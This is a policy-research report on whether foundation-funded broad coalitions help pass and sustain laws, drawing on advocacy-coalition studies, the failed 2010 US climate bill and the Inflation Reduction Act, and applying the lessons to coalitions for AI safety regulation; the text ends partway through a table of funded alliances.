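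These studies also recorded which groups took the same side, but little about who funded them. They count a coalition whose members funded themselves the same as one that a foundation assembled. Lorenz's measure of money covers campaign contributions, not grants between allies. So there is reasonable evidence that support from varied groups helps prominent bills a little, but almost no quantitative evidence that funding a more varied coalition helps.

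### Which laws survive

A law also has to outlast the government that passed it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, largely the work of insiders, lasted until the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. By late that year the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. The loss of Biden's order does little to show that narrow support was to blame, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order, even one that many unions support.

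In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after they passed. He argues that a reform's survival depends heavily on whether it changes later politics. It can do this by breaking up the institutions that served the old system, or by leading companies and citizens to make plans and investments that they would lose if Congress reversed course.

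Airline deregulation passed in 1978 and has lasted. Congress closed the board that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their networks for open competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut tax rates in exchange for closing loopholes, passed with majorities of both parties. But it left the lobbyists and the tax-writing committees in place, and Congress added new tax breaks over the following years.

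The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, began with much narrower support, passing without a single Republican vote. When Republicans tried to replace it in 2017, the organisations opposing the replacement represented a much wider range of interests than those supporting it, as LegBranch notes, and the attempt failed. By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and hospitals and insurers had come to depend on income from it. The coalition that protects a law may therefore form after it passes, because of the benefits it provides.

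A group's leaders may also endorse a law that its members will not defend. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, backed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. Many older people objected to paying for the expansion, and Congress repealed most of it the next year. Union members might likewise not defend an AI law that their union's president supported.

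Lasting alliances can take decades to build, which is too long for a donor who expects dangerous AI within a few years. *The Power of Coalitions* describes how, between 1980 and 2010, a broad group of advocates for patients, including labor and some medical providers, became an accepted partner in California's health policy, which business had previously dominated. Transformer points out that British campaigners against slavery formed their committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, and needed about three more decades to end slavery.

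A law's contents could matter more to its survival than which groups endorsed it. An AI law would have defenders if it created an office with its own staff, made companies invest in reporting systems, and gave workers a right that they came to use. A rule that only makes a few companies test for catastrophic risks would have fewer defenders, because people don't notice when it prevents a disaster. Allies could protect such a rule if it were in the same law as something they valued, but Congress can repeal one section and keep the rest. A union that would fight for a section on workplace monitoring would probably fight for the testing section only if its members had come to care about testing too, and a one-year grant leaves little time to persuade them.

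## Do shared beliefs or money hold a coalition together?

How much a short grant can achieve depends on why organisations work together. A union that allies with an AI safety group because they agree about something important could stay after the grant ends, while one that joins because it needs the money may leave. Political scientists have tested versions of both ideas, mostly in disputes about fish, wolves, land and climate change.

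### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. They studied one *policy subsystem* at a time, meaning a topic, a territory and everyone who tries to influence policy on that topic there, including officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and journalists. Finnish climate policy is one example, and American AI policy is a newer one. Ingold and colleagues noted in 2025 that a subsystem's boundaries are unclear when its issue has only just reached the political agenda. A teachers' union, for example, may think of classroom chatbots as education policy and hardly notice that it is now involved in AI policy too.

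Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs into three tiers. *Deep core beliefs* concern human nature, justice, identity and the ranking of ultimate values, and include a person's place on the political left or right. They apply to every subject and very rarely change. *Policy core beliefs* apply to a whole subsystem and cover how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare matters most, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. People change them slowly, if at all. *Secondary beliefs* concern details, such as the wording of a rule, the budget of a programme or the usefulness of a tactic.

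The framework's central hypothesis is that organisations coordinate with others that share their policy core beliefs. Deep core beliefs are too general to tell a group whom to work with on a bill, and secondary beliefs are too specific to support a lasting alliance. In this framework, an *advocacy coalition* is a set of people or organisations that both share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions.

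In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain how coalitions overcome their members' temptation to leave the work to others. Shared beliefs make coordination easier because partners have less to negotiate. Partners can also coordinate loosely, by sharing information or adjusting their own plans, without drawing up a joint one. And in bitter conflicts, people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier called the "devil shift", and this makes staying out of the fight look dangerous.

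Another of the framework's hypotheses is that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in their policy core. This could cause trouble for a mixed coalition, because one member may be willing to give up an aim that is central to another.

### Resource dependence

According to Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory, organisations seek out whoever controls the resources they need but can't produce themselves, such as money, legal authority, expertise or access to politicians. On this view, a parents' group might work with an AI safety group because the safety group has lawyers or knows a donor, even if the two agree on very little.

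The theories overlap. Later versions of the Advocacy Coalition Framework list money as one of six resources that coalitions use, along with formal authority, public opinion, information, skilful leaders and supporters they can mobilize. The theories differ on how partners choose each other.

### Fish, wolves and land use

To test what holds a coalition together, researchers usually ask each organisation what it believes, whom it works with and whom it considers influential. They then check whether shared beliefs or perceived influence better predicts who works with whom.

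In 2005, Christopher Weible studied a dispute between conservationists and fishing interests over fishing restrictions in California marine reserves. He found that groups tended to coordinate with others who shared their beliefs, according to *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025). A companion article on the same reserves, *Comparing Policy Networks* (Weible and Sabatier, 2005), distinguished between information, ally and coordination networks. Similarly, a union could exchange drafts with an AI safety group for years without considering it an ally.

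Henry (2011), in *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks*, surveyed 506 people involved in land-use and transport planning in five regions of California. These people sought out partners who shared their beliefs and systematically avoided those who didn't. A potential partner's influence made no difference across the network as a whole, though it may have helped people choose among partners they already agreed with. If AI policy works the same way, a rich funder would attract groups that already lean towards its views and have little effect on others.

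Simon Matti and Annica Sandström studied Swedish policy on large carnivores such as wolves and bears, an issue that sets livestock owners and hunters against conservationists. In 2011 they also found that groups coordinated with those that shared their beliefs, and found no sign that groups sought out influential partners. Their 2013 follow-up, *The Defining Elements of Advocacy Coalitions*, found that agreement on secondary matters also helped explain who worked together.

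The clearest contrary result comes from *Explaining Coordination in Collaborative Partnerships* (Calanni, Siddiki and colleagues, 2015), which used interviews and questionnaires from ten American marine aquaculture partnerships between 2009 and 2011. These partnerships brought together people with conflicting interests. Members chose whom to coordinate with based mainly on whom they trusted and who held resources they needed, and less on shared beliefs.

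### Larger tests

Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* that earlier researchers had often asked about the wrong beliefs. A belief that everyone in a subsystem shares gives nobody a reason to prefer one partner over another. They therefore looked for the ten statements that most divided organisations in each country, regardless of tier.

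They had answers from 753 organisations involved in climate policy in 11 countries. Agreement on the divisive statements predicted long-term collaboration in ten of the countries, and in five it was the strongest predictor of their three measures of agreement. In Finland, the median country, their estimates imply that the odds of collaboration were about 2.6 times as high for the most similar pair of organisations as for the least similar pair, if nothing else differed. In Japan they were about 15 times as high. But organisations in all 11 countries also tended to collaborate with those they considered influential, as resource dependence theory predicts.

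Almost nobody in these surveys disputed that climate change was happening, but nuclear power, which looks like a secondary question about methods, was among the most divisive topics in nine countries. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's popular principle that humanity must stay in control of AI may be a similar point of easy agreement. If a union and an AI safety group both endorse it, that is little evidence of whether they could work together. Agreement on a principle that many people oppose, perhaps criminal liability for executives, would be better evidence.

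Agreement could also result from working together. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, examined this with nearly two decades of data on Swiss climate policy. They identified beliefs from organisations' submissions to public consultations and partnerships from separate surveys, at three points in time. Organisations that agreed were more likely to start or keep working together. Contrary to the framework, agreement on policy core beliefs mattered no more than agreement on secondary ones. Perceived influence had no clear effect.

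Working together also changed beliefs, but only indirectly. If organisation A worked with B, and B agreed with C, A tended to move towards C's views. There was no clear sign that A moved towards B because the two worked together. A funder who hopes a grant will gradually persuade a union might therefore do better to bring it into a circle of groups that already agree than to deal with it one to one. That is a lot to infer from 79 Swiss organisations, but there is little other evidence on the question.

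A 2023 review by Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues, which Satoh and colleagues quote, called the link between shared beliefs and coordination one of the "most established findings" in research on the framework. The link seems real, but its strength varies a great deal for reasons that matter to a funder.

### Why the results differ

The level of conflict probably explains much of the difference between the wolf and aquaculture cases. In an open fight, choosing a partner means choosing a side, and an organisation that works with the enemy may lose its own supporters. In the aquaculture partnerships, people who disagreed had already agreed to talk to each other. Shared beliefs therefore mattered less, and members could consider who was reliable and who had something useful to offer.

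Political institutions have a similar effect. Across nine countries, Satoh and colleagues found that organisations worked more with like-minded and influential partners where election winners can govern without much compromise than where institutions force parties to share power. The United States has two dominant parties but strong states, so this result doesn't apply neatly there. Shared beliefs also mattered in Switzerland, where parties share power about as much as in any country.

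Researchers also disagree about which beliefs belong in which tier. Philip Leifeld found that German pension politics divided over specific remedies, such as more immigration or more women in paid work. Some scholars would call beliefs about these remedies secondary and count his result against the framework, while others would call them policy core and count it as support.

For a funder, the biggest weakness of these studies is that they barely measure money. Most measure resources by perceived influence, but a ministry can be influential without paying anyone, and a foundation that funds half a coalition can be almost unknown outside it. The aquaculture study came closest by covering the resources members needed, but these could include knowledge or authority. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a network in which some members pay the others.

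The contrast between partnerships and fights still suggests how a funded AI coalition might develop. When a funder brings the groups together for a workshop to draft a list of principles, the coalition resembles an aquaculture partnership, and trust and money can do a lot to hold it together. Once there is a bill, with industry lobbyists and a deadline, it starts to resemble the dispute over marine reserves, and the members' beliefs about the bill matter more than the goodwill they built at the workshop.

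### Three groups on three tiers

Suppose an AI safety group, a union and a child-safety group are considering an alliance. Real organisations vary, but their beliefs might look something like this.

| Tier | AI safety group | Union | Child-safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | People alive now owe a great deal to future generations | Workers should have collective power over their working lives | Adults must protect children, even at a cost to business |
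| Policy core: the main problem | A few developers may build systems that nobody can control | Employers use AI to monitor, underpay and replace people | Companies sell products that harm minors |
| Policy core: who should act | A national regulator with technical staff | Unions, through contracts and labor law | Parents, through the courts and state law |
| Secondary | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Notice before an employer installs AI | Age limits for companion chatbots |

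The three groups differ in all four rows of the table, but they share at least one policy core belief that it leaves out: AI companies won't restrain themselves, so the government has to make them. Many companies and politicians reject this belief, so it is divisive in the way Karimo and colleagues found to matter. It also gives the groups a common opponent, and the devil shift may make that opponent look even worse to them.

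Their shared aims fit together unevenly. Whistleblower protection fits best, because extending it to another kind of worker takes little away from the others.

Audits are harder to agree on because each group wants something different checked. The AI safety group wants auditors to test whether a model can help make a weapon, the union wants them to check software that disciplines workers, and the parents want them to read what a chatbot tells a lonely 13-year-old. This work requires different auditors, and a legislature may pay for only one kind. On liability, the groups may want to sue different companies. Parents want to sue the chatbot's maker, while a worker dismissed by an algorithm will usually want to sue the employer. The AI safety group cares most about making developers pay enough in damages to deter a disaster, but deterrence works badly if the disaster would bankrupt the company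 or leave nobody to sue.

A simple version of the calculation that Karimo and colleagues used shows how misleading the overlap can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI safety group and the union each rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both give a 5 to "people must stay in control of AI" and to "companies should pay for the harm they cause", so the distance between them on these two statements is zero. The AI safety group gives a 5 to licensing powerful models, a 3 to letting Congress override state laws in return for federal testing, and a 5 to stopping the construction of very large data centres. The union gives these a 3, a 1 and a 1, the last because some of its members build data centres. The gaps are 2, 2 and 4, and the square root of the sum of their squares is a distance of 4.9, out of a possible 6.9. The two groups could look like natural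 allies or near-opponents depending on which statements a grantmaker asks about.

The tiers also help predict how the three groups would bargain. The table lists testing for dangerous abilities as a detail, and for the union it is one, but the AI safety group can hardly give it up without giving up its reason for existing. If a committee chair offers strong limits on workplace monitoring in exchange for dropping the tests, the framework predicts that the union will accept. It also predicts that the AI safety group would give up the monitoring limits to keep the tests, and neither group would be acting in bad faith.

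The union's leaders may also have more room to compromise. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected leaders of groups that serve their members' material interests to have more freedom in the positions they take than leaders of groups that exist for a cause. A union president who wins a good contract can probably survive an awkward vote on AI testing, while the head of a small AI safety group who bargained away the tests might lose staff and donors within weeks. Studies of this and related hypotheses have had mixed results, so the claim about union leaders is a reasonable guess at best.

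### When the funder leaves or a new issue arrives

Suppose the three groups have worked together for two years while a foundation paid for a coordinator and for a policy analyst at each of the smaller groups, and the foundation then stops paying.

If shared beliefs held the alliance together, the groups should keep the same positions and keep coordinating in cheaper ways, such as exchanging drafts and telling each other how they plan to testify. They would probably do less, because they would still need money to pay analysts. If resources held it together, the parents' group should look for another partner with money or access, and its positions may shift towards that partner's. The union has its own dues and should change less under either theory, so its behaviour is poor evidence for either one.

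Losing the coordinator may harm a coalition more than the salary suggests. *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (Henry, Lubell and McCoy, 2011) found that brokers, who bring their contacts together, connected the members of like-minded coalitions in four Californian regions. If the broker leaves before the members know each other well, the coalition could break up even if its members agree.

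Suppose the alliance faces a new issue, such as a proposal in Congress to pause construction of the largest data centres. On a belief-based account, the alliance should split if members think the issue concerns their basic purpose, as the BlueGreen Alliance of unions and environmental groups split over a pipeline. If they see it as a detail, they can disagree about it and keep working together on whistleblower protection. On a resource-based account, a group that depends on the grant has a reason to keep quiet about the pause while the money lasts. A funded coalition may therefore look more united in public than an unfunded one, and its funder could easily mistake this silence for agreement.

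Some alliances hold together for reasons other than shared beliefs or money. In *Normative, rational, and relational motives in crosscoalition coordination*, a study of a training programme for refugees, Aerne and Bonoli (2022) point out that groups also coordinate with others whose beliefs they don't share, and discuss personal relationships as one of the motives. Max Tegmark's months of conversation with Randi Weingarten could have produced an alliance based on a personal relationship, which might depend on both of them staying in their jobs. Existing ties between organisations also help coalitions form and endure, according to a research review published by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025), though in politically divided communities often only one side joined at first. An AI coalition that wants both conservative churches and progressive unions may need to recruit them together from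 the start.

### What evidence would separate the two

The end of an alliance is weak evidence of whether shared beliefs or money held it together. Partnerships in Swiss climate policy changed often, with no AI safety funder involved. Of all the partnerships that Kammerer and Ingold recorded in either of the first two surveys, about six years apart, only a tenth appeared in both, though some of that turnover may reflect changes in which organisations answered. A parents' group that stops attending hearings after a grant ends may hold the same beliefs as before but have laid off the person who attended.

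A funder can learn more from the positions a group takes and how it uses its own resources. A union is probably sincere if it opposed a ban on state AI laws before anyone offered it a grant and keeps a lawyer working on the subject afterwards at its members' expense. So is a parents' group that publicly opposes its funder on one bill while taking its money for work on another. It would be more worrying if a group had never mentioned dangerous models before its grant, adopted the funder's wording during it and dropped the subject within a few months of the last payment.

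Even this pattern could have a cause other than money, since a group might learn about a risk from its partners and later turn to other issues because news coverage changed. Comparing grantees with groups that didn't get the money would help. Before choosing grantees, a funder could ask every applicant the same questions about divisive proposals and whom they work with, then repeat them a year after the grants end. If the applicants that narrowly missed out changed their positions and partners about as much as the grantees did, money was probably not the main cause. With only 14 projects, as in the Future of Life Institute's programme, one funder would learn little from the averages, but several funders could pool their results.

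## Did narrow funding sink the 2010 US climate bill?

In the late 2000s a few large American foundations put hundreds of millions of dollars into climate policy, much of it through experts and professional environmental groups. Many of those groups supported a climate bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate in 2010. Some critics concluded that the foundations should have funded organised support around the country instead of an insider strategy. AI safety funders now hear much the same advice, so it matters whether different grants could have saved the bill.

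### A plan written by experts

Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, hired the consultancy California Environmental Associates to work out where climate money would do the most good. The consultants consulted more than 150 experts and ranked possible measures by their cost and by how much carbon they would save. Their report, *Design to Win* (2007), gave priority to a legal limit on carbon emissions. Donors were then giving about $200 million a year to climate work, and the report called for another $600 million a year.

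The experts were mostly scientists, policy analysts, conservationists and officials. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet (2011) complained that the plan contained no meaningful discussion of the social and political side of the problem. The plan's central figures are gigatons of carbon saved by cleaner power stations or better buildings, which are of little use to a donor trying to work out how to get 60 votes in the Senate.

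In 2008 the Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create a foundation called ClimateWorks, according to Hewlett's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. The Packard and McKnight foundations joined it. The journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley, in *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), put the three foundations' total commitment at over $1.1 billion over five years. The money was for work around the world, much of it unrelated to Congress. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to AI safety and biosecurity in 2026 alone.

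Nisbet looked at 1,248 grants made between 2008 and 2010 by nine foundations following the plan. The grants totalled $368 million, or perhaps $560 million allowing for missing records. About half of the $368 million went to 25 organisations, 14 of which were leaders in the push for the climate bill. But only $39 million, about a tenth, went to work linked in the records to the bill's main policy. Analysis of policies and their economic effects received $48 million.

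Nobody seems to have measured how much of this climate money reached grassroots groups. The figures usually cited come from Hansen's *Cultivating the Grassroots* (2012), which covers environmental grants of every kind by several hundred large foundations from 2007 to 2009. Hansen found that 15 percent of the money was meant to benefit disadvantaged communities and 11 percent paid for "social justice" strategies, her proxy for organising and advocacy on behalf of the worst off. In 2009, the 2 percent of environmental groups with budgets above $5 million received half of all contributions and grants.

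These figures make the funding look narrow, but they don't directly measure organising, because a big organisation can have local chapters, as the Sierra Club does, and a small one can consist of three lawyers. Hansen also reports a survey in which members of an association of environmental funders classified 74 percent of their climate money as advocacy, organising and public policy. That category is broad enough to include both a Washington lobbyist and a church organiser in Ohio.

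### The bargain with business

The bill's main policy was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell spare permits to those that can't, and the limit falls over time.

Congress had used a similar system against acid rain in 1990, with support from both parties and at a lower cost than expected. Environmental groups hoped to repeat this success. In January 2007 some of the largest, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) with the heads of more than two dozen big companies. Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating how fast emissions should fall and which industries would get free permits. They published their blueprint on January 15, 2009, five days before Barack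 Obama became president.

The companies mattered because the bill needed Republican votes in the Senate, and USCAP's members assumed that business leaders could win them. A minority of senators can block most bills by filibuster, or refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome one. Everyone involved expected some Democrats from coal and oil states to vote no.

In June 2009 the House passed its version, the Waxman-Markey bill, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, and a switch of four votes would have defeated it. Over the summer, members of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings about the climate bill and health care. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats and their allies with 59 Senate seats. Three months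 later an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, making it harder to offer oil-state senators more drilling in exchange for their votes. Lindsey Graham, the last Republican seriously involved in the negotiations, pulled out around the same time. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

### Skocpol's explanation

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote the best-known account of the failure, *Naming the Problem* (2013). The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned both her report and Bartosiewicz and Miley's, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Skocpol writes in her report that the fund left the contents to her.

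Skocpol thinks the alliance with business favored the companies from the start. A power company could bargain inside USCAP for free permits while also belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups needed an agreement more than the companies did and couldn't campaign for anything tougher without breaking it, so they kept making concessions.

USCAP's members had also misjudged the Republicans. Skocpol averaged the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The gap between the parties' averages grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, on a scale of 100. John McCain, the Republican campaigners were counting on, was already voting with his party's leaders on the environment by 2007. Environmental groups compile these scores every year, so they already had evidence of the shift.

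Republican voters were also becoming more sceptical about global warming. In Gallup polls, the share of all Americans who worried "a great deal" about it rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007. Concern then fell, and scepticism grew fastest among Republicans. Skocpol attributes much of this to conservative think tanks and to Fox News, which ran 190 stories on climate change in 2007, up from 39 the year before, many of them presenting it as a hoax or a matter of dispute. From 2009, wealthy conservative donors and about 900 local Tea Party groups made compromise dangerous for Republican politicians by backing their primary rivals.

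Some of her evidence for this last point comes too late. Mike Castle, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, lost his Senate primary in September 2010, two months after Reid gave up on the bill. But Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in May, while the Senate talks were still going on, and his colleagues noticed.

Finally, Skocpol argues that the bill's supporters had no organised network in the states. Insiders wrote the legislation while others ran advertisements about green jobs and energy independence. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they knew what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year.

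She compares the climate bill with the health care law that passed in March 2010. In 2008 Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with no history in health policy, began funding Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. HCAN raised $47 million, including about $27 million from Atlantic and $9 million in dues from member groups. Groups on its steering committee generally had to contribute at least $500,000 in staff and other resources, including $100,000 in cash. HCAN had partners in dozens of states before Obama took office. When Brown's victory nearly killed the health bill, these partners pressed wavering Democrats to finish it, even though it no longer included the public insurance plan that HCAN had campaigned for.

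The Clean Energy Works coalition employed about 200 organisers across 28 states to campaign for the climate bill. Its members included about 50 religious, labor, national security and minority rights groups, so it looked like the broad alliance that Skocpol says was missing. But it started in the summer of 2009, after the House had voted, and its job was to build support for a bill that others had written. An AI safety funder who brought in unions and parents' groups only once a bill was in trouble would be repeating this approach, and would have little idea whether those groups would have supported the bill if they had helped to write it.

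### Recession, timing and money

Unemployment rose sharply while Congress considered the bill, which may explain some of the public's loss of interest. In Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), an economist replying to Skocpol cited his own finding that people searched less for "global warming" in states where unemployment was rising. He had also found that conservative members of Congress from poor districts with high emissions did not vote for limits on carbon. If those members were responding to local jobs and energy costs, a better-organised campaign could not have won their votes just by improving their opinion of environmentalists.

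Skocpol answers that health reform passed during the same recession. She also cites research by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, who tracked public concern about climate change every three months and found that the economy had a modest effect on it, while what politicians in each party said and did had a larger one. The comparison with health reform is weaker than it looks, because a family afraid of losing a job has obvious reasons both to want health insurance that doesn't depend on it and to fear a higher electricity bill.

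Many environmental leaders blamed the climate bill's failure on health care reform, since Obama had put it first. Skocpol points out that the climate bill moved faster than health care reform in 2009 and that the White House helped get it through the House. But she gives the Senate's timetable too little weight. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for only a few months, and the Senate spent most of that time on health care.

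On Obama's leadership, Bartosiewicz and Miley quote an environmental lobbyist who recalled asking the White House to do more. Rahm Emanuel, the chief of staff, told the campaigners "to get me some Republicans." Skocpol doubts that Obama could have persuaded Republicans whom the Environmental Defense Fund had been courting for years, and she is probably right.

The other common explanation is that industry outspent everyone else. Nisbet disputed this, suggesting that the effort to pass the bill "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history." He estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, against $259 million for conservative groups and industry associations. Pielke (2011), who had reviewed Nisbet's report before publication, wrote that the fight was between "two Goliaths". Skocpol thinks Nisbet considerably overstated the reformers'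 resources and calls his claim that the reformers could match their opponents "partially debunked".

Nisbet's method gives some reason for doubt. He had to guess how much of many groups' spending went to climate, assuming, for example, that it was 80 percent of the Sierra Club's policy spending. Much of the money was also of limited use in Congress, because US tax law restricts lobbying by charities. By Nisbet's figures, only 19 percent of the environmental groups' climate spending was free of those limits, compared with about two thirds of their opponents', which works out to roughly $75 million against $170 million. His lobbying totals are closer, at $229 million for the bill's supporters and their business partners and $272 million for its opponents. But they cover lobbying on every subject, and more than half of the opponents' total came from the US Chamber of Commerce, which was also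 fighting the health bill.

So the bill's supporters were well funded compared with earlier environmental campaigns, but they had less money than their opponents for work that influences votes. More grants to charities, large or small, would have narrowed that gap only slightly.

### Could organising have found the missing votes?

In 2003, ten Senate Democrats voted against an earlier bill to limit emissions. If ten Democrats had also opposed the bill in the spring of 2010, the other 49 Democrats and independents would have needed 11 of the 41 Republicans to reach 60 votes. Even if a campaign like HCAN's had won back five of the ten, the bill would still have needed six Republicans, and by then none was willing to vote for it.

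HCAN never had to solve that problem. The health bill passed the Senate with votes from Democrats and independents alone, and Congress made the final changes through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. HCAN's local partners pressed Democrats to vote for something their party had wanted for decades. Its influence even on Democrats is uncertain. People in the Senate told Skocpol and a colleague that HCAN had not mattered much. Skocpol thinks they underestimated it, but nobody has counted the votes it changed.

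In April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap-and-trade, with many Democrats among the 67, and a new permit system might not have qualified as a budget measure anyway. If reconciliation had been available, the climate bill would have needed only 50 votes plus the vice president's. With ten Democrats opposed, supporters would have had 49, so one good campaign in a single coal state might have been enough.

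It's also far from clear that grassroots groups would have campaigned for this bill. Hansen writes that people living near polluting plants tended to oppose cap-and-trade, because a plant that bought extra permits could keep polluting their neighbourhood. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth thought the bill gave too much to industry. Grants to such groups might well have increased organised opposition to it.

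Skocpol preferred an alternative called "cap and dividend", in which the government would sell all the permits and send most of the money to the public in equal shares. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed a version in December 2009 that would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. It was 39 pages long, while the cap-and-trade bills ran to over a thousand. Skocpol thought unions, churches and pensioners' groups might rally behind it, though she conceded that unions with members in coal or oil might side with their employers. She did not think it could have passed in 2010, because it came late and had no coalition behind it.

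Narrow funding therefore probably didn't sink the bill. More money for grassroots groups from 2007 onwards might have kept a few more Democrats on board and produced a bill that voters could understand, but it's hard to see how it would have won over six or more Republicans when their party was punishing compromise. Skocpol doesn't really claim otherwise. She wrote that changes in the Republican Party had made the insider bargain "virtually impossible to pull off", and she expected that the broad movement she wanted would take years to build, with the next real opportunity probably coming after 2016.

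The funders' worse mistake may have been relying on business leaders to win Republican votes without checking whether those leaders could do it. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake with a union or a church. It would help to know, before paying an ally, which legislators are undecided and whether any of them listen to that group. Republican politicians and voters are more divided about AI companies than they were about carbon limits in 2010, so conservative allies may be able to win more votes now.

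### What the funders changed

The failure led to some painful reviews. One called the effort both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". ClimateWorks had still not put that review on its website when the Chronicle of Philanthropy described it in *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*.

Nisbet later studied $556 million in grants that 19 foundations made in the United States between 2011 and 2015. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* that the foundations were still trying to influence federal policy but had moved much of their money to regions, states and cities. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that about 27 percent went to communication, media and mobilisation, though much of that went through the major environmental groups. Gunther (2018), in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, quotes Nisbet's summary that the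 foundations still favoured insiders who negotiated and compromised over outsiders who specialised in organising.

Total giving grew much faster after that. Foundations' climate grants more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, to $1.9 billion, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion over ten years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped*. Some of the new money went to groups representing poor and minority communities, often through intermediaries that split large grants into small ones. But Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* still described environmental justice as an "emerging focus" that funders might not continue to support.

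### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The law offered tax credits and grants to people and companies that bought or built cleaner technology, rather than putting a price on carbon. Congress's budget analysts first valued these incentives at about $370 billion over ten years. Most forecasters expected the law to cut US emissions in 2030 to about 40 percent below their 2005 level, compared with roughly 30 percent without it.

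The law had something for nearly every group in a broad coalition. Developers got credits five times as large if they paid standard local wages and trained apprentices. The BlueGreen Alliance of unions and environmental groups had wanted these conditions, though critics say they slow projects down. Polluted neighbourhoods could apply for grants, and manufacturers got credits for making batteries and solar panels in the United States.

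This broad coalition won no Republican votes. The bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, because Democrats used reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The last Democratic vote came from Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. He settled the bill's contents in private talks with the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, and got more oil and gas leasing in return for his vote, over the objections of many environmental justice groups. The coalition probably helped keep the other 49 Democrats and independents together through a year and a half of negotiations. That mattered a great deal, but only because the bill could pass with 50 senators.

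Republicans repealed much of the law in July 2025, also through reconciliation and with a vice president's tie-breaking vote. They ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for home insulation and rooftop solar panels at the end of the year. New wind and solar farms could still get credits if construction began by July 4, 2026, or if they were running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, large batteries and carbon capture lasted longer, with new restrictions on projects linked to China. Congress also took back unspent money from several grant programmes, including the one for polluted neighbourhoods, and the Trump administration cancelled many grants the government had already awarded.

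The parts of the law that survived mostly had support from business and some Republicans. The neighbourhood grants owed more to grassroots allies than any other part did, and they had almost no protection once Democrats lost power. The wage rules did better, since they still applied to the remaining credits.

By Patashnik's reasoning, the factories and jobs that the law paid for should have given it defenders. Most of the new factories were going to Republican districts, and in 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all the energy credits, but nearly all of those still in the House voted for the repeal the next year. A few Republican senators from states such as Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, won the extra year for wind and solar farms to start construction. Many of the factories had yet to open, and the law was less than three years old when it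 was repealed, while the Affordable Care Act had seven years to gain defenders before its repeal vote.

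## What happened when foundations paid for alliances across movements?

The climate bill's funders mostly backed insiders, but American foundations have paid for broad alliances several times since the 1990s. They have funded unions and environmentalists seeking green jobs, state coalitions against smoking, a campaign by left and right to put fewer people in prison, and a network that defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

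| Alliance | Who paid, and known sums | What recipients agreed to do | What they gained | What broke | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGreen Alliance, from 2006 | Member unions, government and foundations, including $2.75 million in general support from Hewlett, 2010–2015 | Speak jointly for green jobs | Wage rules in the 2022 climate law | The Laborers' union left in 2012 | The alliance and most of its unions |
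| SmokeLess States, 1993–2004 | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, $88–104 million | Reduce smoking, and from 2000 work only on laws | Higher cigarette taxes in 35 states | The wider movement split over a deal with the industry | The laws, but few of the coalitions |
| Coalition for Public Safety, from 2015 | Koch Industries and three foundations, about $5 million at the start | Campaign together for less imprisonment | Groundwork for the First Step Act | Partners disagreed over proof of criminal intent and over sentencing | The law |
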